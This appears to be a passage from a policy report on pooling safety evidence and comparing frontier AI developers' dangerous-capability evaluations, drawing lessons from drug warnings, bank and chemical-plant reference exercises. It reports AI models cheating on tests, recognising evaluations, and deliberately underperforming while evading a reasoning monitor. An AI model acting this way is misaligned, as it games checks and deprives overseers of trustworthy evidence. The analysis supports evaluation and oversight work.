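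In many of the trials, doctors also asked every patient about suicidal thoughts at regular visits, and those answers showed no increase in risk among patients taking an antidepressant. These patients may have been more willing to mention suicidal thoughts between visits, or the routine questions may have missed brief episodes. The pooled result is still strong evidence of a difference in reported events, but weaker evidence that the drugs made young people more likely to kill themselves.

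### The warning and its possible harm

The FDA's staff disagreed about when to tell the public. Andrew Mosholder, an FDA reviewer, had found a similar increase by early 2004 using the companies' own labels. His managers did not let him present this conclusion at a public meeting that February because they wanted to wait for the new classification. They could not have known that it would eventually support his finding, but the government could have published his result as provisional and let doctors decide how much weight to give it.

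In October 2004, the FDA ordered manufacturers to put a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, on all antidepressants. It extended the warning to young adults in 2007. Critics soon argued that the warning was frightening families away from treatment. *Early Evidence on the Effects of Regulators' Suicidality Warnings* (Gibbons and colleagues, 2007) reported that suicides among young Americans rose by 14% between 2003 and 2004. Other researchers objected that prescriptions fell mostly after 2004, too late to explain that rise.

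*Changes in Antidepressant Use by Young People and Suicidal Behavior After FDA Warnings and Media Coverage* (Lu and colleagues, 2014) found, from the records of 11 American health plans, that teenagers' use of antidepressants fell by nearly a third compared with the earlier trend, while poisonings with psychiatric drugs rose by about a fifth. The number of suicides did not change. Critics replied that many poisonings of this kind are accidents or recreational overdoses, and that other national data showed no similar rise in self-harm. In *Health Affairs*, Soumerai and colleagues (2024) reviewed the better-designed studies and concluded that the FDA should consider replacing the boxed warning with a routine one.

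There is fairly good evidence that the warning reduced treatment, but it is much less certain that it increased suicide. These studies compared the years before and after the warning, when much else was changing, whereas the original analysis compared randomly assigned patients. A regulator can therefore be right about an industry-wide risk and still do harm in how it announces the risk. An industry-wide warning is more dangerous in this way because it affects every product at once. If an AI regulator warned hospitals against all AI models because of a weakness most of them shared, some hospitals might stop using a model that was helping patients and go back to something worse.

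### Conditions that made the comparisons work

The regulators could draw useful conclusions because companies either had to supply the data or were well protected when they did, because somebody applied common definitions, and because there were many similar things to compare. Frontier AI partly meets the first condition. It could meet the second with some effort, but the third is much harder to meet.

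| Condition | Offshore oil | Airlines | Medicines | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply of data | Compulsory inspections | Voluntary, with strong protection | Regulator asked for trial data | Partly compulsory, mainly in the EU |
| Common definitions | Standard templates and a central committee | MITRE converts airlines' categories | Experts classified events again | Few so far |
| Comparable units | Nearly 100 installations | More than 9 million flights | 4,582 patients in 24 trials | About ten leading developers |

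In the EU, the AI Office can demand information, but it may never hear of isolated near misses. Airlines began sharing data on such events only after the FAA agreed not to use it for punishment. The AI Office would struggle to make that promise because it also enforces the law, so it might need an intermediary like MITRE. It should also decide at the start which inspectors may see the results, given how long the FAA's inspectors have waited for access.

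Companies can collect their data before common definitions exist. The FDA's experts classified events years after the trials, using the companies' written descriptions. A panel could do the same with the few dozen unauthorised actions by AI agents that became public in 2026, judging each one without knowing which developer's model was involved. This would take perhaps a few weeks if the developers had kept full records and the regulator could obtain them. It is harder to make results comparable afterwards when companies have run different tests. For this reason, bank regulators give every bank the same portfolio to assess, and HSE's inspectors took their own templates to every platform.

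AI's main weakness for pooled review is its small number of comparable units. Ten developers are far too few for the kind of statistics the FDA used, and their models change every few months. There are many more test runs, but repeated runs in one faulty environment add little independent evidence. Records of AI incidents also lack a placebo group. Testers can create something similar by rerunning a scenario with one detail changed, as Anthropic did after its incidents, but they would have to do this with every developer's model before comparing the models.

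KP3 is therefore the most practical model for AI. HSE reached its main conclusions about 33 operators by asking the same questions everywhere and comparing the answers, without estimating any risk ratios. If an AI regulator found that seven of ten developers had never tested whether their monitoring could stop a model in the middle of an attack, it could decide what to ask for next without calculating a confidence interval.

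## Whether frontier AI safety evaluations can be compared across developers

HSE's inspectors could compare 33 oil and gas operators because they used the same templates on every platform. AI developers mostly choose their own tests, run them on their own models and decide which scores are worrying. A regulator can rarely tell from the published scores whose model is more dangerous. It can often see whether one developer's models are becoming more capable, and usually see which dangers the developers have not tested for.

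### What has to match

Suppose developers A and B both report that their model scored 60% on a virology test. The two scores mean the same thing only if the developers agree on all of these points:

- the threat: who the attacker is and what he wants to do
- the threshold: which score counts as worrying
- the tasks, and whether the model could have seen the answers in training
- the version of the model
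- the safeguards: whether the model could refuse, and whether filters were on
- elicitation: the prompts, extra training, time and computing budget
- the harness: which tools and how much memory the model had
- the number of attempts, and whether the best or the average counts
- scoring, including what happens to refusals and cheating
- the human baseline: whose performance the developer compares with the model's
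- test awareness: whether the model appears to know that it is in a test

If two developers use different thresholds but publish their raw scores, a reader can apply either threshold to both sets of scores. Different harnesses are harder to correct for because they may change the scores themselves, and a reader can't work out what one developer's model would have scored in the other's harness.

### How three developers tested for biological weapons

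Biology is a good place to look for comparable results because three leading developers have used the same test. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from the non-profit SecureBio, consists of questions about how to solve problems in a virus laboratory. The table uses Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). Anthropic and Google have since released newer models. A "helpful-only" model is a version not trained to refuse dangerous requests.

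| | Anthropic: Claude Opus 5 | OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra | Google DeepMind: Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers considered | People with basic technical training; well-resourced teams | Novices; experts | Actors with low to medium resources |
| VCT threshold | 22.1%, the experts' average | 31%, about the 80th percentile of experts | No fixed score; experts judge all the evidence together |
| Other tasks | Planning how to obtain a virus, evading DNA screening, designing RNA | Fixing laboratory protocols, predicting how proteins and viruses behave | Open-ended questions, expert red-teaming |
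| Model version | Several snapshots | Released model, plus a helpful-only version for some tests | Full tests on a similar earlier version, limited tests on the final one |
| Refusals | Includes a helpful-only version | Counts them both as failures and as successes | Biology section does not say |
| Tools and time | Up to 24 hours and a GPU for design tasks | Python and web search for one design task | Biology section does not say |
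| Attempts | Eight on design tasks | Not given for VCT | Several per VCT question, with the answers shuffled |
| Score reported | Best of any snapshot | Both ways of counting refusals | Share correct over all attempts |
| Human comparison | Virologists; 57 specialists for RNA design | Virologists and other scientists | What an attacker could find on the internet |
| Test awareness | Separate check for deliberate underperformance | Separate experiments on deliberate underperformance | Solved 3 of 11 situational-awareness challenges |

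Even on VCT, a reader cannot tell whether Opus 5 or Astra did better. OpenAI gives Astra 55.8% if a refusal counts as a wrong answer and 63.1% if it counts as a right one. Astra therefore refused about 7.3% of the 322 questions. If OpenAI had left those questions out, the score would have been:

55.8 / (100 − 7.3) = 60.2%

SecureBio left out refusals when it tested a pre-release version of Astra, and got 57.8%. Anthropic reports 59% for Opus 5, the highest score from any version it tested. Whether Opus 5 scores above or below Astra therefore depends on which rule is used. With 322 questions, chance could also move either score by about five points.

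According to OpenAI, 57.8% was the highest VCT score that SecureBio had observed, although Anthropic had published a score of 59% for Opus 5 six weeks earlier. SecureBio may not have tested Opus 5, or may have tested it differently, and a regulator would have to ask to find out.

The VCT thresholds matter less here because both companies' current models score far above them. A model that scored 25% would have exceeded Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's.

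### Two tests with the same name

Anthropic and OpenAI also each built a test called "AAV capsid packaging prediction" with the company Dyno Therapeutics. AAV is a harmless virus that doctors use to deliver gene therapy. The model has to predict which altered versions of the virus's protein shell will assemble properly, a skill that might also help someone design a dangerous virus.

OpenAI gave Astra web search and 5,000 examples with known results, then asked it to predict the results for 1,100 more. OpenAI measured how well the predicted order matched the true one, where 1 is a perfect match. Astra scored 0.528, below OpenAI's threshold of 0.600. Anthropic gave Opus 5 no examples with known results and no internet access. Opus 5 exceeded Anthropic's threshold, which was the performance of ESM-2, a protein model that anyone can download.

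The companies' results differ at least partly because they set their thresholds differently. ESM-2 scored only 0.288 on OpenAI's version of the test, so Astra would also have been above the threshold under Anthropic's rule. A regulator that recorded only "above threshold" and "below threshold" would conclude that Opus 5 was the more dangerous model. The tests also measure different skills, since OpenAI's rewards learning from data and Anthropic's depends more on what the model already knows.

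How a developer scores refusals can decide whether a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI's 60-question test of practical laboratory knowledge has a threshold of 80%. Astra's results are consistent with 38 right answers, 16 refusals and six wrong answers, which is 63% if refusals count as failures and 90% if they count as successes. OpenAI used the higher figure, which is cautious because a model that refuses may well know the answer. But under this rule, a model that refused every question would score 100%. OpenAI attributes most of the large jumps in its adjusted scores to Astra's safety training, not to greater knowledge.

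### Whether the danger levels match

OpenAI's "High", Anthropic's "CB-1" and Google's "CBRN Uplift Level 1" are the closest equivalents for biological risk. (CB stands for chemical and biological, and CBRN adds radiological and nuclear.) All three concern attackers who are not leading experts, but the definitions differ:

- **High:** The model gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe threat.
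- **CB-1:** The model significantly helps people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage.
- **CBRN Uplift Level 1:** The model helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add to the expected harm "at severe scale" in Google's chosen scenarios.

A model that could help science graduates but not complete beginners might meet CB-1 without meeting High. Google's level depends on expected harm, so a capable model could stay below it if Google thought few attackers would try or succeed. Its definition also refers to an attacker's resources, which differ from training.

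Anthropic treats Opus 5 as having reached CB-1 and OpenAI treats Astra as High, whereas Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached Google's own level. This doesn't show that Gemini was less dangerous. Anthropic says that it is difficult to be fully confident whether a model passes CB-1 and that it applies the label conservatively. When OpenAI classified its ChatGPT agent as High, it acknowledged having no definitive evidence that the agent met the definition. A regulator's count of models with these labels would reflect the companies' caution as well as the models' abilities.

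The higher levels match less well. OpenAI's "Critical" level for biology covers a model that helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that completes the whole engineering process without people. Anthropic's "CB-2" level requires a model to replace the scarce specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise need. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that its Mythos 5 model had not crossed CB-2, but called this judgement much less clear than for earlier models. It also said that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. If that help enabled an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, Mythos 5 might be Critical by OpenAI's definition.

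Cyber levels are even harder to compare. OpenAI classifies Astra as Critical because it believes Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help. Anthropic summarises Opus 5's cyber abilities as better than those of Opus 4.8 and worse than those of Mythos 5, both its own models. Google found that Gemini 3 Pro had reached an early-warning threshold for Google's first cyber level, but not the level itself, after the model solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in an older set and none of 13 in a newer one.

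The Michael Dukakis Institute argues that nobody outside OpenAI can say whether "Critical" corresponds to another developer's level. The institute was promoting its own proposal for a registry of dangerous capabilities, but the definitions support its argument. A regulator can reasonably treat High and CB-1 as describing roughly similar dangers, but has no good basis for treating Critical and CB-2 as equivalent.

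### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

Scoring rules can have a much larger effect on tests of general capability. METR measures a model's "50% time horizon", the length of task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Task length means how long the task would take a person, not how long the model can keep running, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR used more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day.

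In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
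| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The estimate is so sensitive because it depends heavily on the longest tasks. If a model succeeds at most of these, METR has to estimate the task length at which its success rate would fall to half, without any tasks that long to check against. Excluding the attempts in which the model cheated removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

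The choice of rule also changes Sol's rank. According to Transformer, Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos at 11.3 hours. At over 270 hours, it would be far ahead of both.

METR considered none of the three figures robust. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was probably not far beyond the best existing models. A regulator that read only the time horizon would have missed the evidence behind METR's conclusion.

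None of the rules is right for every purpose. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for measuring how much legitimate programming a model can do. But a model that breaks into a test's hidden files has shown a skill that matters to a regulator worried about cyberattacks. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat, so two evaluators could use the same rule and still get different results.

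### The harness and the number of attempts

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, and a model's score depends on how many moves it needs compared with people. In September 2026, ARC Prize, which runs the test, scored GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). The standard harness let Astra carry forward only the notes it wrote. The other, called the Provider Adapter, also preserved its private reasoning and condensed long conversations.

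| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's best score was 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. At the same reasoning effort, scores in the two setups differed by up to 80 points. Astra scored higher with the Provider Adapter and no extra reasoning than in the standard harness at maximum effort.

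In July, OpenAI had found a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol, described in its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped old moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old moves instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI benefits from high scores, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra support OpenAI's explanation.

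TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW itself, compared scores from different harnesses. They compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in that harness, so it still led by about 55 points, rather than 92.

Testing every model with the same harness does not make the results fully comparable, because the harness may suit one developer's models better than another's. ARC Prize defends the standard harness as the fairest way to compare models, and uses another harness to show what a model can do with its developer's own features. A regulator assessing danger would also want to know what a model can do with those features, since a capable attacker would use the best software available.

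The ARC Prize and METR results come from capability tests, and solving puzzles or programming tasks is not dangerous in itself. But developers use similar software to test for dangerous abilities. A harness that discarded a model's reasoning could make it fail a long simulated cyberattack for the same reason that Sol struggled with the puzzles.

The number of attempts matters too. Anthropic and OpenAI both use ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI gave Astra five attempts at each flaw and awarded full credit if any of them achieved complete control. Under this rule, a model that succeeded half the time on every flaw would score at least:

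1 − 0.5⁵ = 97%

Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI thinks that training on old flaws may have inflated the result. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled and used a different published flaw. OpenAI therefore built a newer version of the test with flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. A developer comparing its own model on this version would need to check that the model's training data also ended before those flaws were disclosed.

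### Models that recognise a test

Two developers could match all their methods and still get misleading results if one model recognised the test and behaved differently. In its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR saw the model reason extensively about the evaluation environment. thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* reports Anthropic's finding that this earlier model could often distinguish tests from real use even when it didn't say so. A developer that only searches a model's written reasoning for mentions of a test would therefore undercount how often the model recognises one.

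OpenAI has measured how well two models, Astra and Sol, could hide deliberate underperformance. It told them to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and both models' accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told them to avoid detection, a program that monitored their reasoning caught less than 11% of Astra's deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra underperforming on purpose if the model tried to hide it.

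These experiments show that Astra can hide its ability when told to, but not that it does so unprompted. They still weaken comparisons based on low scores. If Sol and Astra both failed a dangerous task, a regulator would have more reason to believe that Sol's failure was genuine, because Astra is better at hiding a deliberate failure. A high score is more reliable in this respect, since a model can't easily fake ability it lacks unless it cheats or has seen the answers.

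### What developers leave out of their reports

Readers can correct for some differences in method, but only if developers describe their methods. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of such reporting, covers evaluations in general rather than safety evaluations specifically. It analysed about 102,000 published results from 635 benchmarks and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt or the limit on answer length. Where developers and outsiders had both reported on the same thing, developers supplied none of the required details, compared with 16.6% for outsiders.

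Reuel and colleagues also found that 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark had a result from only one party. When several organisations had reported the same measurement, their results differed by more than the study's 5% threshold about half the time. These figures don't apply directly to tests for dangerous abilities. But such tests are usually harder for outsiders to repeat, because test writers often keep the questions secret so that they don't end up in models' training data.

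Evidence on safety tests is more limited and quickly becomes outdated. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) found that, by July 2025, only Anthropic out of seven developers had reported a trial measuring how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, some with only the internet and others also with a version of Claude without safeguards. OpenAI and Google have since cited laboratory trials of their own or others' models. In November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared developers' wider testing. It listed their tests and recorded methodological details such as elicitation and human baselines.

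Sometimes the whole report is late. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report, which critics said broke its public commitments. With other reports, readers have to look elsewhere for the evaluation method. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* refers them to the card for Gemini 3 Pro. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers chemical, biological and cyber abilities. But the model has two modes, one of them with a single agent, so readers would need to know which mode xAI tested to compare its scores with another model's.

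Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely reveals the exact conditions of a test, or whether a developer softened or withheld bad results. Outside testing does not fully remove this doubt. For example, METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its evaluation of Sol. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but also that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

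### What a regulator can still conclude

Raw scores from different developers are the weakest basis for a conclusion. A regulator can use them to notice a very large difference and ask about it, but the Astra results show that even an 80-point gap can come from the harness. To treat the size of a gap as meaningful, the regulator would need the same test, run in a documented way on both models.

Rankings are somewhat more reliable, because a change in method may shift every model's score without changing their order. But the order of Opus 5 and Astra on VCT depends on how OpenAI counts refusals, and Sol's place depends on how METR counts cheating. A regulator should trust a ranking only if one evaluator tested all the models or if the order stays the same under every reasonable scoring rule. Astra's lead over Sol on ARC-AGI-3 meets this requirement better than most, since both models have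 scores from the standard harness and the gap is wide.

Comparing a developer's new model with its older ones works better, as long as the developer reruns the older models. OpenAI did this with the capsid test, on which Astra scored 0.528 and Sol 0.529, so a regulator has fairly good evidence that Astra was no better at that task. Anthropic said it had kept its three older biology tests essentially unchanged, and Opus 5 scored 59% on VCT, compared with 47% for Opus 4.8. This is decent evidence of improvement, though choosing the best snapshot could exaggerate it slightly if Anthropic tested more snapshots of the newer model.

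Scores copied from old documents are much less useful. OpenAI warns that its old and new scores on harmful requests are generally not comparable, because it changes the questions, policies and grading. In September, it dropped two of its tests for novel biological threats and added three. It also corrected Astra's results on a health test 19 days after publishing them, because it had set up the test wrongly.

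A developer's danger levels can change even when its test results don't. Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached an early-warning threshold for CBRN risk. Gemini 3 Pro's VCT score was not significantly different from Deep Think's, and it did better on another biology test, but Google found that it did not reach the threshold. Google had revised its *Frontier Safety Framework*, which has since reached version 3.1, to focus on expected harm in the real world instead of capability alone. That may be a better measure, but a regulator that looked only at the threshold findings would think the risk had fallen.

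Gaps in testing are the easiest thing to find, because a regulator doesn't have to put the scores on one scale. The biology results from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already reveal two:

- **Chemical weapons:** Anthropic did no dedicated chemical red-teaming for Opus 5. OpenAI listed ten tests for chemical and biological risk, all of them biological, and used the results for the whole category. Google did red-team chemical scenarios.
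- **Human trials of the current model:** Google relied on preliminary results from a laboratory trial that included Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model. OpenAI referred to previous laboratory studies. Anthropic skipped human trials because it considered Opus 5 no more capable than Mythos 5.

Each company had a reason for its omission. OpenAI considers biological weapons potentially more severe than chemical ones, and human trials are slow and expensive. But a chemical attacker could choose the model with the weakest safeguards against chemical weapons, and a regulator reading one document at a time might accept the same omission repeatedly. The regulator would first have to ask whether the developers had run tests they didn't publish.

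### Why some variety is worth keeping

If every developer ran the same tests, their results would be easier to compare, but a blind spot in those tests would affect every developer at once (a common-cause failure). Suppose a test has a 30% chance of missing a danger. If a regulator ran three independent tests of this quality on each model, the chance that all three would miss the danger would be 0.3³, or 2.7%. Real tests are rarely fully independent, so the benefit would be smaller.

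Anthropic's work on Opus 5 shows how an unusual test can change a conclusion. On the automated biology tests, Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 or slightly better. Anthropic then asked both models to plan a 24-hour project, with a $10,000 budget, to design 30 proteins that would attach to one target but not to a nearly identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early version of Opus 5 delivered 17 unranked designs on one attempt, after giving up on part of the goal, and nothing on the other, because it had spent too long checking its own work.

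Three runs are weak evidence, but they exposed a practical weakness that the shorter tests could not. Short tests could equally underestimate a model that would do well on a long project. In SecureBio's tests, Astra was better than Sol at reproducing published biological AI models, about the same on a test of knowledge about human pathogens, and worse on another biology test. A regulator that required only one of these tests would get a different impression depending on which one it chose.

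Standard tests can also become less useful over time. OpenAI thinks that two of its four tests for the High level in biology may have become too easy to distinguish between new models. Developers with an incentive to score well or badly on a single official test might also train their models for it, which is harder to do when there are several tests and some are unpublished.

Varied tests make comparisons difficult, and a developer that chooses its own tests can also choose ones that make its model look safe. When one developer's unusual test reveals a weakness, the rest of the industry benefits only if someone passes the finding on.

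## Ways to make evaluations comparable

A regulator can find out how much developers' testing methods differ by giving every developer the same model and asking each to test it in its usual way. Apart from chance, any difference between the results must then come from the methods. Bank regulators and safety engineers have run several of these reference exercises. They are more expensive than rules about what a test report must contain, but they can reveal differences that reports alone would not show.

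### Banks that rated the same borrowers

A bank has to fund part of its lending with capital, which is mostly shareholders' money that can absorb losses. Its capital ratio is its capital divided by its risk-weighted assets, a total in which risky loans count for more than safe ones. Many large banks calculate the risk weights with their own models, so a bank with an optimistic model needs less capital for the same loans. By 2013, several studies had found that average risk weights varied widely between banks. Regulators had to work out whether some banks really had safer loans, much as the NRC had with its reactors.

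The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013) compared how 32 banks from 13 jurisdictions rated a common list of 46 governments, 77 banks and 1,287 companies. Each bank estimated how likely a borrower was to default and what share of the loan the bank would lose if that happened. The analysis mostly excluded borrowers to which a bank had no real exposure, because banks probably took more care over estimates that affected their own business.

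The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier, but agreed much less on how risky they were. For many of the governments, even the middle half of the banks' estimates of the loss after a default covered a range 25 to 35 percentage points wide.

To show what this meant for capital, the Basel Committee assumed that every bank had a capital ratio of 10% and replaced each bank's risk weights with the group median. The ratio of the most optimistic bank fell to 7.8%, and that of the most cautious rose to 11.8%. For 22 of the 32 banks, the ratio moved by no more than one percentage point. Eight of the other ten banks had a higher ratio after the change, so most of the outliers had been more cautious than their peers.

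The median isn't necessarily right. Supervisors visited 12 of the banks and found that some outliers had applied estimates based on medium-sized companies to very large ones. Others had seen so few defaults that their staff had used judgement to adjust the estimates. The capital figures are also based on the assumption that each bank treated its other loans to governments, banks and companies the same way, although the companies on the list made up less than a tenth of its corporate lending on average.

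In a second report that year with the same title, the Basel Committee compared how 17 banks modelled the risk of invented trading portfolios. For the two most diversified portfolios, the standard deviation of the capital requirements was 24% to 30% of the average. The analysts then recalculated one common risk measure with three choices made the same for every bank, including how many years of market data to use. The spread shrank by only about a third. The rest came from differences in how the banks calculated the portfolios' past daily gains and losses. AI developers could agree on the settings that are easy to write down, such as the number of attempts, and still get quite different scores.

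The Basel Committee proposed to narrow banks' choices and improve what they disclosed. It did not want to remove all the variation, because the financial system could become less stable if all banks modelled risk the same way.

### Seven teams and one ammonia plant

Safety engineers have used reference exercises to measure disagreement between risk analysts. In the ASSURANCE project, which ran from 1998 to 2001, seven European teams assessed the same ammonia storage plant. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes a refrigerated tank that held 15,000 tonnes, ten smaller pressurised tanks, a pipeline, and terminals for ships and lorries. The teams visited the site together, and the coordinators gave them all the same documents and answers to questions. Each team then listed the hazards and calculated the risks.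 Finally, the teams worked through small case studies so that the coordinators could trace where the teams' results had diverged.

The teams' estimates of how often accidents would happen and how severe the consequences would be differed greatly. Teams that took probability into account still ranked the accidents in much the same order, but their ranking could be completely different from that of teams using deterministic methods, which do not weigh accidents by their probability. Some of the disagreement was over definitions. Boring, Hendrickson and colleagues (2008) report in *Issues in Benchmarking Human Reliability Analysis Methods* that the teams defined terms such as "catastrophic event" and "likely event" differently, though they agreed on which accidents mattered most.

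In an earlier exercise with 11 teams, also on an ammonia plant, teams that used the same general method still got different results. They had chosen different input data and made different assumptions. Teams using a standard method for AI tests could also get different results if the method did not specify these details.

European nuclear analysts ran four similar exercises in the 1980s, on system reliability, common-cause failure, human error and the course of accidents (Poucet, 1991, *Insights from the benchmark exercises and impact on methodological development*). In the exercise on common-cause failure, ten teams studied the backup water supply of the Grohnde reactor in Germany (*European benchmark exercise on common cause failure analysis*, 1987). Fifteen teams from eleven countries took part in the exercise on human error (Poucet, 1988). The organisers needed three rounds before the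 teams were analysing the same tasks in enough detail for a fair comparison.

In an early exercise on system reliability, each team estimated its own margin of error, but Lauridsen and colleagues note that these ranges were significantly narrower than the spread of the teams' answers. The analysts had allowed for uncertainty in their data, but not for how differently another competent team might approach the problem. An AI developer's confidence interval usually has the same limitation, because it reflects the number of test questions but not the choice of harness.

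Boring and colleagues point out that none of the chemical exercises compared the teams' answers with real accident data, so nobody could say which team was closest to the truth. They were helping to prepare a better test, which would compare analysts' predictions of human error with how real crews performed in a nuclear simulator in Norway. In a later American study, several teams applied each method, so researchers could separate the effect of the method from that of the people using it.

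### A reference model for AI developers

A regulator could run an AI version in four steps:

1. It chooses a model, fixes the version, and gives every developer the same access.
2. Each developer tests the model for one danger, such as help with cyberattacks, using its own tasks, harness and scoring rules.
3. Each developer reports the score, whether the model crosses its threshold, and how far wrong the score might be.
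4. The developers repeat the test with one choice aligned at a time, so that the regulator can see how much each choice matters.

The regulator would learn directly whether one developer's methods find more danger than another's. If three of five developers judged the reference model dangerous and two did not, the regulator would know that the five companies' judgments of their own models could not be treated as equivalent.

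Whoever pools the safety cases might also want to use the reference model's results to correct developers' other scores. Suppose developers A and B use the same questions but different harnesses. A's method gives the reference model 40%, and B's gives it 60%. A reports 55% for its own model and B reports 65%, so B's model appears to be ten points ahead. But A's model beat the reference model by 15 points and B's beat it by only five, so A's may be more capable.

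This correction works only if a harness raises or lowers every model's score by about the same amount. The ARC-AGI-3 results suggest that it doesn't, because changing the harness affected some settings of one model much more than others. The regulator should therefore treat the reversal as a reason to doubt B's lead, not as proof that A is ahead.

An open-weight model, which anyone can download, is a convenient reference model because every developer can run an identical copy. But developers might agree about a fairly weak model and disagree about a stronger one, just as the banks' results typically varied more for complex trading positions. Using several models of different strengths would help. If the regulator chose one developer's commercial model, that developer would have an advantage because its staff would know how to get the best from it.

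Developers might also take unusual care over a test they knew a regulator would compare with others. The banks were less able to do this when they rated existing borrowers, because they had already made those estimates for their own use. An AI regulator could ask for the developer's test records for the reference model and its own latest model, then check whether the developer had spent similar time and computing power on both.

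A regulator could create a reference AI model with a known answer, which is an advantage over the ammonia plant. It could train a model to decode an invented cipher only when the prompt contains a certain phrase, then see which developers discover the skill. This would test elicitation against the truth rather than the average opinion. A planted ability may be easier or harder to find than one a model picked up in training, so success would be encouraging but not conclusive.

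### Joint tests and an exchange between rivals

Government institutes have taken some steps towards comparable evaluations. In November 2024, an international network of AI safety institutes announced its first joint test, led by the American, British and Singaporean institutes. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model, for general knowledge, made-up answers and multilingual ability. Further rounds in 2025 covered safety in more languages and the behaviour of AI agents. Because the institutes tested the same models, they could look for differences caused by how each had run or graded a test. But they planned the tests together, so the exercises provide little evidence of how much results differ when each organisation chooses its own tests, as developers do.

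In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran some of their own internal safety tests on the other's public models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and published the results that August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested several OpenAI models, including GPT-4o and o3.

One of OpenAI's tests measured how often models made up facts. The Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions, whereas OpenAI's reasoning models refused far fewer and gave more wrong answers. A scoring rule that penalised only wrong answers would therefore favour Claude, while one that rewarded correct answers would be more favourable to OpenAI's models. A company that tested only its own models might never notice how much its scoring rule affected the results, because its models may all refuse at similar rates.

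OpenAI warned that the comparison wasn't exact, since the companies had different access to each other's models and knew their own much better. Each company could compare both families of models on its own tests, but the companies didn't measure the same danger in two ways on one model. They could do this with fairly little effort in another round by agreeing on the danger, keeping their methods separate until both had finished, and then comparing their conclusions.

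### Rules for what a report must contain

Reporting standards take much less work than reference exercises because developers only have to write down what they did. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), METR staff contributed to two such standards. STREAM sets out what companies should disclose to show that their tests are rigorous, and at that time focused on chemical and biological weapons. AEF-1, from the AI Evaluator Forum, covers the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations.

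STREAM asks developers to explain how a test relates to a real threat, how they built and scored it, how they elicited the model's abilities, and how people performed on the same tasks. The current biology reports leave out some of this, including the number of attempts behind GPT-6 Astra's virology score. If developers filled these gaps, a regulator could tell which scores not to compare, but it still couldn't correct for a difference in harness.

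AEF-1 addresses the relationship between the evaluator and the developer. An evaluator with three days and a heavily filtered model may find less than an evaluator with three weeks and full access, even on the same tasks. Brundage and colleagues report that developers usually grant access to non-public information through individual contracts, and that the public rarely sees the terms. Developers can also substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of these assessments. Outsiders therefore can't easily check how many evaluations would meet a standard like AEF-1, though a regulator could ask for the contracts.

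Evaluation Cards collect what organisations have already published instead of asking them to fill in another form. The software identifies names that may refer to the same model, such as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4", and records which part of a test each score comes from. For example, Reuel and colleagues trace a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, to its accuracy on one section of a version called MATH-500. A reader who compared that figure with another model's score on the full set would be comparing results on different problems.

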